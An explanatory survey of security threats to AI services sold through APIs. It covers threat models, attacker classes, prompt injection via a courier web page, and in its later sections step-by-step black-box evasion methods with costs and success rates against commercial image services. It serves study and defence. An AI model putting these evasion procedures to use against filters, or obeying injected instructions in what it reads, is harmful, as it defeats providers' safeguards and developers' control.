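# Security of AI Services Sold Through APIs: Threat Models and Black-Box Attacks

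## What is an AI API, and who might attack it?

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program requests a service from another. With an AI API, the customer's program sends an input over the internet, the provider's computers run a machine-learning model on it, and the provider sends back the output. The customer never receives the model itself. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) describes how large cloud companies, which already rented out storage and computing power, began selling "machine learning as a service" so that firms could use a model without building or maintaining the systems that run it.

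Those companies encrypt data in storage, in transit and, with special hardware, during computation. But a model trained on private data can leak some of that data even if the data itself stays encrypted, which is the starting point of the survey by Luqman and colleagues. In many attacks on AI services, the attacker likewise sends the kind of inputs the service is built to accept and doesn't need to break any encryption. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, which Microsoft uses in its security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warned that many attacks begin with legitimate access to an API.

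A classifier assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog", "wolf" or "cat" for a photograph. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. It then turns the logits into confidence scores (probabilities that add up to 100%) by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat" become confidence scores of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

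A language model does the same calculation over a much longer list of labels, called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To extend a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An API that reports these probabilities usually gives their logarithms, or log-probabilities, so 66.5% becomes about −0.41. In both kinds of model, the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, determine the scores, so anyone who has the parameters and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

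### One request, from login to bill

A furniture shop might run a help assistant on a hosted language model. When a shopper asks about a late sofa, the shop's program puts a system prompt before the question, containing the developer's standing instructions ("answer only questions about orders and deliveries"). It may also add the shopper's order record and a page from the courier's website. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of hosted language models, calls this step context assembly. The developer controls this step, and the provider sees only the combined text.

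The request arrives at the provider's gateway with an API key, a secret string that ties it to a paying account. The gateway checks the key and then the account's rate limits. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists ceilings on requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and gives server load as a reason for them. Whichever ceiling the customer reaches first applies. In OpenAI's example, an account allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute reaches its limit after 20 short requests, even though it has used few of its tokens. These ceilings also limit how many experiments an attacker can run from one account.

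The input filter comes next. On Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, separate classifiers grade each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level scale from safe to high. Customers can add a classifier that looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make the model break its provider's rules. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if a prompt fails, the call ends with an error and the customer gets no answer. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the error also names the category that set off the filter. Developers need that detail to deal with false alarms, but an attacker can use it to learn which check to work around.

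A prompt that passes is processed with other people's prompts on a shared computer. According to Zhou and colleagues, the serving software groups tokens from several customers into one batch, runs them on the same chips, and keeps intermediate results so that prompts with the same opening need less work. This lowers the price of an answer, but it also means that one customer's request can change how long another's takes.

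The model then writes its reply token by token, and the output filter grades it. If the customer asked for the whole reply at once, Azure normally withholds a reply that fails and marks it as filtered. If the customer asked for streaming, the service sends each segment as it becomes ready and stops when it detects a forbidden one, so the reader keeps the earlier text. If the filter breaks down or takes too long, the request completes without it, and Azure notes this in a field that the developer has to remember to check. Microsoft has chosen availability over strictness here, which is defensible for a furniture shop but less so for a children's tutor. The company also monitors use of the service for signs that a customer is breaking its terms.

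Finally, the provider bills the customer by the token. A sample response on Microsoft's community site lists 34 tokens in the prompt and 138 in the reply, for a total of 172. It has separate counts for cached tokens and for reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models write before the final answer. Providers often charge for that text but hide it, so customers can't count those tokens themselves.

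### What the API returns

The provider decides how much of the model's working to send back, and that decision does a good deal to determine which attacks are practical. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), divide image classifiers' APIs by their output:

- All scores: the customer receives the confidence score of every label. This suits a service with few labels.
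- Top scores: the customer receives the few most likely labels with their scores. Google's Cloud Vision, which draws on tens of thousands of labels, works this way, since no ordinary user wants the full list.
- Label only: the customer learns "dog", or "match" and "no match" from a face-recognition service, and nothing more.

Suppose an attacker wants the dog photograph to pass for a wolf and changes a few pixels. If the API returns scores, "dog" might drop from 66.5% to 65.9%, which tells the attacker that the change helped. If the API returns only labels, it returns "dog" both times, and the attacker learns nothing until the label changes. Query-based evasion, the search for such changes by trial and error, therefore depends heavily on whether the API returns scores or only labels.

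According to a survey by Suya and colleagues, most commercial prediction services return top scores, yet researchers have studied this case the least. The survey covers 164 attacks, and its chart shows only one existing method designed for top scores. When the team adapted other methods to this case, the result beat the earlier method but still did worse than attacks that use only the label. Because an attacker can always ignore the scores and use the label alone, this gap reflects the state of the research and is not evidence that returning scores is safe.

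Language models add a fourth kind of output, text alone. The customer sees the tokens the model generated but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, which makes them more like the top-scores case. Every API also reveals how long the answer took, whether or not the provider intends it to.

### Threat models and black-box access

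A service can be judged secure or insecure only against a specified attacker. A threat model describes that attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access to it, budget, and what they stand to lose if caught.

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), a paper on copying models through their APIs, assumes that attackers know nothing about the model's architecture or parameters and can only send queries, without measuring timing. An attacker may want a copy that does the original's job about as well, or one that gives the same answers as the original, including wrong ones, to rehearse other attacks on the original. Because these goals require different things of a copy, a defence that prevents the first might not prevent the second.

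Some papers define the threat model formally. A second survey with the short title *SoK* (2026), which covers attackers who collude, represents each attacker as a list of seven sets covering objectives, capabilities, knowledge, and access to the model and its training data. Researchers can use this notation to merge two attackers into one and examine what they could do together.

An attacker's query budget and the consequences of being caught matter more with a commercial service than with a model in a laboratory, because every query costs money and leaves a record. Suya and colleagues list three limits on the number of queries: the provider's rate limits, the price, and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. Some attackers can't make any queries, such as a malware author who has to get past a victim's scanner without testing against it first. The consequences of suspicion depend on the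 account. Someone who can open a new account in minutes loses little when the provider closes the old one, whereas an employee misusing a company's account may lose a job. It therefore matters whether a provider can revoke a customer's access promptly, a question that Marshall and colleagues put to Microsoft's reviewers.

Threat models distinguish most sharply between attackers who can only use a model and those who possess it. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) formally defines such an attacker as having none of the victim's model, code or data, only an access token obtained as a legitimate user. An attacker with "white-box" access has the model's parameters, and can calculate exactly how changing each pixel would change each score. They can do this as often as they like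 on their own machine, where no provider counts the attempts. Some attacks, such as model extraction, are then unnecessary because the attacker already has the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) treats the white-box attacker as a worst case for testing defences, and the black-box attacker as the most practical one, since the attack runs through an interface that is open for normal use. A range of "gray-box" attackers falls between the two. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data much like the training data. A black-box attacker can move part of the way towards the white-box position by using a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target.

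Attackers with black-box access can often make only a small number of queries, but either condition can occur without the other. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The attacker cannot read the model but can query it without limit.

### From prediction services to language models

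Before anyone sold access to a chatbot, researchers had used the APIs of 2010s prediction services to copy models and work out whether a given record was in the training data. Hosted language models are vulnerable to both attacks. Zhou and colleagues identify three changes that came with the newer services.

An image classifier receives pixels as input and its instructions are in the provider's code, whereas a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In the furniture shop's request, the system prompt, the shopper's question and the courier's web page all reach the model as tokens in a single sequence. Developers want the system prompt to outrank the shopper and the shopper to outrank the web page, but nothing in current models enforces that ranking. If the courier's page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it. Security researchers call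 this prompt injection.

Unlike a classifier, a language model also has a policy that attackers can try to make it violate. The provider promises that the model will refuse certain requests, and some users try to make it comply anyway. For predictive systems, NIST's taxonomy lists three attacker goals: disrupting the service, making it err, and extracting private information. For generative systems it adds a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses. These attackers want the model to work well on a task the provider has ruled out.

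The remaining change is in how services process requests. Earlier classifiers handled each picture separately and kept nothing. A language-model service keeps caches and batches requests, and its customers share the caches and chips, so a customer who carefully measures response times may learn something about another customer's prompt. Charging by the token also creates a conflict of interest, because the provider counts the tokens and earns more when the count is higher.

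### The attackers and the lines they cross

Zhou and colleagues draw five trust boundaries in such a service, each between parties that have no reason to trust each other. The first separates the customer from the API, and everything an outsider learns or influences by querying crosses it. The second separates customers who share the same computers. The third is inside the prompt and separates the developer's instructions, the user's text and material from elsewhere. The fourth separates the customer from the provider, or from a reseller in between. The customer hands over data across this boundary and gets back a claim about which model ran and how many tokens it used. The fifth separates the provider from its own suppliers of training data, model files and software.

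Six kinds of attacker follow from these boundaries. The table restates the classes that Zhou and colleagues define.

| Attacker | Access | Typical aims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Sends queries within a budget; sees text, sometimes log-probabilities | Copy the model, extract data, obtain forbidden answers, override the developer's instructions, exhaust resources |
| Fine-tuning customer | Uploads examples on which the provider trains a custom version | Remove safety training, implant behaviour |
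| Author of content the model reads | Controls a web page, document, email or tool response that enters the prompt | Hijack the task, carry off private context, corrupt answers, inflate costs |
| Fellow customer or observer of traffic | Measures timing on shared computers, or watches encrypted traffic | Infer other people's prompts or answers |
| Dishonest provider or reseller | Sees all prompts, answers and settings | Read customers' data, substitute another model, misreport usage |
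| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or the code that loads them | Plant a backdoor, compromise the host computer |

The rows are not ordered by attacker strength. Someone observing traffic can't read messages but can watch strangers' traffic, which an ordinary user can't do. A dishonest provider can see everything on its own machines but nothing on the customer's. One person can also fit several rows, such as a developer who fine-tunes a model and controls the documents it reads. Ordinary users include rival companies that send queries in bulk and train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. Unlike the other attackers, the supply-chain attacker does damage before anyone sends a query.

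Concern about malicious providers predates language models. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues already listed a provider that recovers its customers' training data and one that plants a hidden flaw in a customer's model. They also worried about resellers, describing a partner who builds a façade over Microsoft's service and uses it to do harm. Per-token billing and resale have added another threat, a provider or middleman who gains by delivering less than the customer bought.

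### What researchers have studied

To compare research on such different attackers, Zhou and colleagues set out six security goals:

- Model and application confidentiality: parameters and system prompts stay secret.
- User and data confidentiality: prompts, answers and training data do not reach people without authority to see them.
- Behavioural integrity: the model keeps to the provider's rules and gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's.
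- Service integrity: the customer gets the model they contracted for, within an agreed tolerance, and pays the published price for the tokens it actually used.
- Availability and cost: the service stays responsive and the bill stays bounded even when someone sends hostile inputs.
- Accountability: people can trace an output to its source and audit the system's behaviour.

They then searched the literature up to June 2026. They kept 91 studies from 2,316 database records and found 29 more through citation trails and targeted searches. Of these 120 studies, 52 present attacks, 50 present defences and 18 are measurements or benchmarks. The first author classified all of them, and the second independently classified a random 30. Their agreement was fair to very good (Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

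Fifty-three studies (44.2%) concern behavioural integrity, which means whether the model keeps to its rules. Another goal, confidentiality of users and data, appears in 46 studies, and confidentiality of models and applications appears in 25. The other three goals together appear in 16 studies (13.3%). A study can count towards more than one goal, so the shares add up to more than 100%. More than half of the studies concern the ordinary user who only sends queries, while three concern the fine-tuning customer. None of the 50 defences addresses attacks that run up a victim's bill, although all these services charge by use.

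The sample is not exhaustive. The paper's searches caught fewer of the papers from 2025 and 2026, and its counts for thinly studied areas are meant as lower bounds. The method also makes the imbalance look smaller than it is, so the 44.2% is a lower bound too. The paper includes only a representative selection from the very large literature on behavioural integrity, whereas its searches for the other goals were meant to find everything, with extra searches for service integrity and cost.

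Twenty of the 50 defences guard against a dishonest provider, mostly through cryptography or by disguising what the customer sends. But only six of the 70 attack and measurement studies examine what a provider could do, and only two of those look at a provider that misreports what it serves. Forty-five of the 70 attack and measurement studies included a commercial service in their tests, compared with 15 of the 50 defences, so nobody has yet shown that most of the published defences work on the APIs that customers pay for.

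## How can an attacker fool a classifier that cannot be inspected?

If someone edits a photograph of a dog so slightly that no viewer would notice, and an image service then labels it "wolf", the edited photograph is an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and showed that such edits could change a network's prediction. Images altered to fool one network also tended to fool others, including networks trained on different data.

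An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a specific wrong label. An untargeted attack is enough to get a banned picture past a filter. Someone who wants a face-recognition service to mistake them for a particular employee needs a targeted attack, which is harder.

### Why a small change can flip the answer

The simplest classifiers are linear, which means they multiply each number in the image by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each number by at most a small amount, ε, can raise the score most by increasing the numbers with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights, because every change then raises the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the total effect as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n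 is how many numbers the image contains. If ε and m are both 0.01, the attacker can shift the score by only 0.01 in an image of 100 numbers, but by 10 in an image of 100,000. If "dog" scores 2 and "wolf" scores 1, a shift of 10 is far more than the attacker needs to change the answer to "wolf".

Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out. People tend to expect a small change to have a small effect, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this is because we live in three dimensions, where there are few small effects to add up.

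Neural networks are not linear, but their designers prefer components that behave in nearly linear ways because these are easier to train. In a network, the gradient does the job of the weights. It is a list with one entry for each number in the image, giving how fast the score rises or falls as that number changes. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the signs of the entries:

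altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of J at x)

Here x is the original image and J is the cost, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases J, which takes a single gradient calculation. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of images altered with an ε of 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

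An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Photographs contain many more pixel values and need a much smaller ε. In one example, an ε of 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a photo classifier. That ε corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the primary cause of this vulnerability is linear behaviour, rather than the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks that earlier explanations had blamed. In their experiments, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under the same attack. Theorists have kept looking for explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites several attempts from 2018 and 2019. An attacker does not need a complete theory,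 because a direction that roughly matches the gradient is usually enough. The methods below all find such a direction without the model's parameters.

### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who can't calculate the service's gradient can train a surrogate model on their own computer and use that model's gradient to make an adversarial example. They then submit the picture to the service.

An attacker can use one model to craft inputs that fool another only if the two make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that fools one tends to fool another. They altered images of digits to fool one network, then showed them to two other models. When the network and a nearly linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear classifier, the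 figure was 54.3%. That is still well above the roughly 11% expected by chance if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits.

Earlier surrogate attacks needed a large labelled collection of data like the target's. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target itself. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right sort, such as ten images of each digit, and choose a type of network that suits the task.
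2. Send the inputs to the service and record the label it returns for each.
3. Train the surrogate on these pairs of inputs and labels.
4. For each input, calculate on the surrogate which small change would most affect the score of the label the service gave, and make a new input by taking a step in that direction.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and go back to the second step.

The new inputs fall in regions where the answer is changing, and these are the regions where agreement between the surrogate and the service matters most. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise as inputs, the surrogates failed to learn. The set of inputs doubles with each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

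Their first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained a model on whatever data a customer uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later MetaMind returned access to a classifier that was right 94.97% of the time. They knew nothing about its design and received only labels from it. Starting from 150 digits that MetaMind had not trained on, they built a surrogate whose adversarial examples, made with an ε of 0.3, fooled MetaMind's model 84.24% of the time. They repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and fooled the model 78.72% of the time. By the doubling rule, the two attacks used about 9,600 and 6,400 labelled inputs.

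The surrogates classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of ordinary digits correctly. This low accuracy matters little to an attacker who wants a model that makes the same mistakes as the target. In a separate test on traffic signs, the least accurate of three surrogates produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from the other two.

Amazon's and Google's services also trained models on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues compared two kinds of surrogate for them, a neural network and logistic regression (a simple linear method). Amazon returned probabilities, but the researchers used only the labels. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified.

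| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both models already misread about 8% of unaltered digits, so the alterations account for somewhat less than the full percentages. The refined method stops doubling the set of inputs after three rounds and then extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round. Three more rounds bring the total to 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. The method also periodically reverses the direction of the steps to keep the new inputs within the range of valid images. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why a surrogate of the same kind did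 so well with 800 queries.

The surrogate need not be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples transferred between neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The surrogate's design still affects the transfer rate, although Papernot and colleagues call its influence limited. In one of their comparisons, the rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% and was highest for a surrogate with the target's exact architecture.

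The main advantage of transfer is that the attacker can stop querying the target once the surrogate is trained. After 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues could alter as many digits as they liked without querying the service again. But their test was easy. The targets were models the researchers had set up on their own accounts, the task had only ten labels, any wrong label counted as success, and the alterations covered almost a third of the brightness range. Targeted attacks on photographs transfer much less well. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack by Liu and colleagues on Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. The attack used several surrogates at once and no queries to the target, and only 18% of its targeted examples worked.

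### Why hiding the gradient is a weak defence

Some early defences made a model's gradient almost zero near ordinary inputs, so an attacker who had the parameters and relied on the gradient had nothing to follow. One such defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. Papernot and colleagues found that it stopped the fast gradient sign method when they applied the method directly to the protected model. The defence failed when they used a surrogate without it, because the surrogate still had a usable gradient and the protected model still had the weaknesses that this gradient revealed.

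Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, gave mixed results in the same paper. The researchers trained a model on alterations of ε = 0.15 and attacked it with alterations of ε = 0.3. It misclassified 10.12% of the examples calculated from its own gradient, but 38.54% of those calculated from a surrogate. The surrogate attack succeeded more often even though it used less information about the model, and Papernot and colleagues conclude that training on small alterations had mostly masked the gradient. When they trained the model on alterations of 0.3, the surrogate attack's success rate fell to 1.31%. It rose to 10.30% when the attack used alterations of 0.4, so the protection weakens when an attacker makes larger alterations than the defender trained on.

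### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the API returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the service, without a surrogate model. The simplest way is to change one number in the image at a time, slightly up and slightly down, and record how the score changes. A colour image 299 pixels wide and high contains 268,203 numbers, so estimating the gradient once would take 536,406 queries.

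Ilyas and colleagues change all the numbers at once, in random directions. For each direction u they query the image twice, once moved a small step σ along u and once moved the same distance the opposite way. With n directions, the estimate is:

g = (1 / 2nσ) × the sum over all directions of [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] × u

F is the score of the label the attacker is interested in. The difference between the two answers shows how steeply the score rises along u, and multiplying this slope by u gives a change to the image. Averaging these changes over many directions estimates the gradient.

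As a small example, suppose an attacker changes two pixels of the dog photograph by x₁ and x₂, and the service's confidence in "dog" is F(x) = 0.6 + 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂. The attacker doesn't know this formula. They start from the unaltered photograph, where both changes are zero, and use a step of 0.1 and the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Direction u | Score after +0.1u | Score after −0.1u | Difference ÷ 0.2 | Multiplied by u |
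|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (1, −1) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The average of the two results is (0.3, −0.2), which is the true gradient. To make "dog" less likely, the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. Four queries were enough to find the gradient exactly because the function is linear and the two directions cover both pixels evenly. Neither condition holds for a real photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 altered copies per estimate for images with hundreds of thousands of numbers, so each estimate was very rough. They then moved every pixel a small step according to the sign of its estimated entry, trimmed any change that exceeded ε, and estimated again from the new position.

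If a service returns scores for only a few top labels, an attacker who wants a picture of skiers to be labeled "dog" can start with a real photograph of a dog. The skiing picture would not have "dog" among its top labels, so the attacker would have no score to raise. The attacker blends a little of the skiing picture into the dog photograph, keeping "dog" on the list, then uses gradient estimates to raise the "dog" score so that more can be blended in. Repeating these steps produces a picture that looks like skiers but is still labeled "dog".

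### Searching with labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the same reversal works when the service returns only a label. Their Boundary Attack starts from any image that already has the wanted label, however different it looks from the original. An untargeted attack can start from random noise. The attacker repeatedly takes a random sideways step, which keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and if the image keeps the wanted label, takes a small step towards the original. The attacker undoes any step that loses the wanted label. The image moves along the boundary between two labels and gets steadily closer to the original. The program shortens the sideways steps if far fewer than half of them keep the label, and lengthens them if half or more do.

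In one demonstration, the attack started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would have seen a cat with no trace of the dalmatian, but the model still classified the picture as a dalmatian. Making the alteration as small as possible took far more queries, an average of 1.2 million per image in Brendel and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier. A leading white-box attack, by Carlini and Wagner, needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations. The final alterations were about as small as those of the white-box attacks, so in this test extra queries made up for the lack of access to the model's internals.

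The two-pixel example shows what the extra queries are for. Suppose the service has only two labels and answers "dog" whenever F is above 0.5. The four queries in the table scored 0.61, 0.59, 0.65 and 0.55, so a label-only service would answer "dog" four times and the attacker would learn nothing about the direction. The attacker first has to find a point on the boundary. Brightening the second pixel by 0.5 brings F to exactly 0.5, and from there the same four steps produce "dog", "wolf", "dog" and "wolf". If the attacker counts each "dog" as +1 and each "wolf" as −1, multiplies each value by its step's direction and averages the results, the estimate is (1, 0). That is about 34 degrees away from the true direction, because the labels don't show that the second pair of scores differed five times as much as the first. Testing more directions would improve the estimate but require more queries.

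Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, based an attack on this calculation. It first finds the boundary by testing the halfway blend of the two images, keeping the half where the label changes, and repeating. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attack then estimates the gradient's direction there from labels, takes a large step in that direction, and searches back towards the original. The Boundary Attack simply stays where it is after a failed step, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack uses both successful and failed queries in its estimate. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, also attributes the improvement to estimating gradients at the boundary.

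In an untargeted test on small photographs, Chen and colleagues' attack kept every pixel within 8/255 of its original value for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Even after 25,000 queries, targeted attacks on larger photographs still altered the images much more than white-box attacks did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a search that starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class can get stuck in a bad region.

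Brendel and colleagues also tried the Boundary Attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognizes more than 500 brand names and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the highest-scoring name. They show five successful examples for each model. These models were harder to fool than the research networks. A few alterations were as small as on those networks, but most were at least ten thousand times larger in mean squared difference, and some left slightly visible noise.

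Label-only attacks also work on data other than images. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes a spammer who sends two emails that are identical except for the word "Sale". If the filter blocks only the email with that word, the spammer knows to disguise it with look-alike characters. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker searches through substitutions. If any message that gets through will do, the spammer also has more freedom than the person with the dog photograph, because there is no original to stay close to.

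### What each restriction costs the attacker

Ilyas and colleagues tested attacks at all three levels of access on one model, Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and correctly classified 78% of unaltered ones. They chose 1,000 test images at random (100 for the label-only attack) and gave each a random target label. An attack counted as a success only if the model returned the target label and no pixel value had changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

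For the two more restricted settings, they assumed the most restrictive case, in which the service returns a single label, with or without its score. The last two columns below convert their median query counts into money and time, using the price they quote for a Clarifai service, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, and the limit of 1,800 requests a minute that Chen and colleagues report for Google's Cloud Vision.

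| Setting | What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited queries | Every label's score | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Partial information | Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Label only | Top label | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

Removing the last score raised the number of queries about 54-fold, to 2.7 million. Without a score, Ilyas and colleagues estimated a substitute by adding slight random noise to the picture 50 times and measuring how often it kept the target label. A picture well inside the "dog" region keeps that label under most disturbances, but one near the edge often loses it. Each substitute score therefore takes 50 queries instead of one. Much of the 2.7 million comes from this particular method, so the figure is not a lower limit for label-only attacks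 in general.

Judging by the table, withholding scores makes attacks slower and more expensive but does not prevent them. A cost of $6,480 per picture would deter someone who wants to post a hundred banned images, but perhaps not someone with one valuable target. Millions of nearly identical queries from one account may also alert the provider to the attack.

Ilyas and colleagues tried the partial-information attack on a commercial product, Google Cloud Vision. It was a harder target than Inception v3 because Google did not publish the full list of labels, the number of labels returned varied from picture to picture, and the scores were neither probabilities nor logits. They started from a photograph of a dog and worked towards one of skiers, allowing changes of up to 0.1, twice the laboratory limit. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Google's service gave "dog" as the top label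 with a score of 91%.

The list still included "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, so the attack had put a false label on top without removing every correct one. This would fool an application that acts on the top label, but might not fool one that checks whether the labels are consistent with each other. The paper demonstrates the attack on a single image and does not give the number of queries it took. One image is enough to prove that a targeted attack on the service was possible in 2018, but not to estimate how often one would have succeeded.

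None of these commercial results measures a service on sale today. By the time Ilyas and colleagues published, Google had already replaced the Prediction API that Papernot and colleagues attacked.

### What later methods improved

Suya and colleagues' survey, *SoK*, covers methods up to 2023. The main difficulty with transfer is that an alteration can fit the surrogate too closely and fail on other models. Later attackers transform the image in various ways while they calculate the alteration, so that it does not depend on one exact version of the image. They also combine several surrogates, smooth the gradient from step to step, or aim to disrupt intermediate calculations, which different models are more likely to share than final outputs. Some train a separate network that produces an adversarial example directly, without a step-by-step search.

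Attacks that query the service improved in two ways. Some researchers kept estimating gradients but chose the random directions more cleverly. Others used random search instead. In its simplest form, random search makes a random change within the permitted limit and keeps it only if the answer gets worse for the defender. According to Suya and colleagues, random search had become the best approach when the size of the change has a fixed limit, whether the service returns all scores or only labels. Gradient estimation tends to be better for making the change as small as possible.

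Hybrid attacks combine a surrogate with queries to the service. The attacker can start the search from an adversarial example made on the surrogate, which may already be close to one that fools the service, or use the surrogate's gradient to choose which directions to try first. The attacker can also use the service's answers to correct the surrogate, then transfer examples from the improved version. This makes fooling a model harder to separate from copying it, and Suya and colleagues expect better copying techniques to produce better evasion attacks.

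The survey also gives reasons to doubt some of the reported progress. Papers often compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers with less information. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack a surrogate, as the newer paper's assumptions allowed, and the newer attack was no longer better. Papers on transfer also tend to run every attack for the same number of steps, although a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. A real attacker has a limited amount of time. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same amount of time, some of the faster ones could run for more steps and reached higher success rates than the original papers had reported.

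## Do evasion attacks work against commercial services in practice?

Papers on black-box evasion have reported success rates above 95% against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) argue that the attacks are less effective against cloud APIs. They point out that most earlier researchers attacked models on their own computers, which is faster and cheaper but skips steps that a commercial service performs on every image.

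### What laboratory tests leave out

In a laboratory test, the attack program usually hands the model a grid of numbers. A customer of a cloud service uploads an image file, which the service decodes and shrinks before running the model. The same three researchers describe their experiments at greater length in *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), where they identify three mistakes in earlier work:

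- Ignoring compression. Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, another image-recognition service, accept JPEG files. The JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail, and it may discard part of the attacker's alteration too. An attacker can avoid this loss if the service also accepts a format that keeps every pixel.
- Using impossible pixel values. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. The Bandits attack, a gradient-estimation method, doesn't keep its test images within this range. A model on the researcher's own computer will process such an image anyway, but a cloud service won't accept it.
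- Altering the picture after resizing. A classifier works on images of one fixed size, such as 299 by 299 pixels. Some researchers shrink the photograph first and alter the small version, which assumes that the attacker knows the size and leaves far fewer pixels to search.

Resizing can make most of an attacker's changes to an image useless. Suppose a service shrinks a 1,200 by 1,200 pixel photograph to 299 by 299 and calculates each new pixel from the four nearest old ones. The small version has 89,401 pixels, so at most 357,604 of the original 1.44 million affect the score. The attacker doesn't know which ones, and changing any of the others has no effect.

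To measure the combined effect, Wu and colleagues built DeepAPI, an image-classification service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that runs three well-known photograph classifiers. They attacked 1,000 photographs through DeepAPI and again on local models, using at most 1,000 queries per photograph and changing no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

SimBA, a simple random search, succeeded on only about 5% of photographs both locally and through DeepAPI, and most attempts used up all 1,000 queries. The Square Attack, which changes random square patches, succeeded less often and needed more queries through DeepAPI than locally. The Bandits attack also had a significantly lower success rate through DeepAPI.

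These results are good evidence that laboratory figures are too high, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed against a commercial service. DeepAPI runs publicly available models on a server that the researchers set up. Wu and colleagues also sent queries to Google and Imagga, but only to time the replies.

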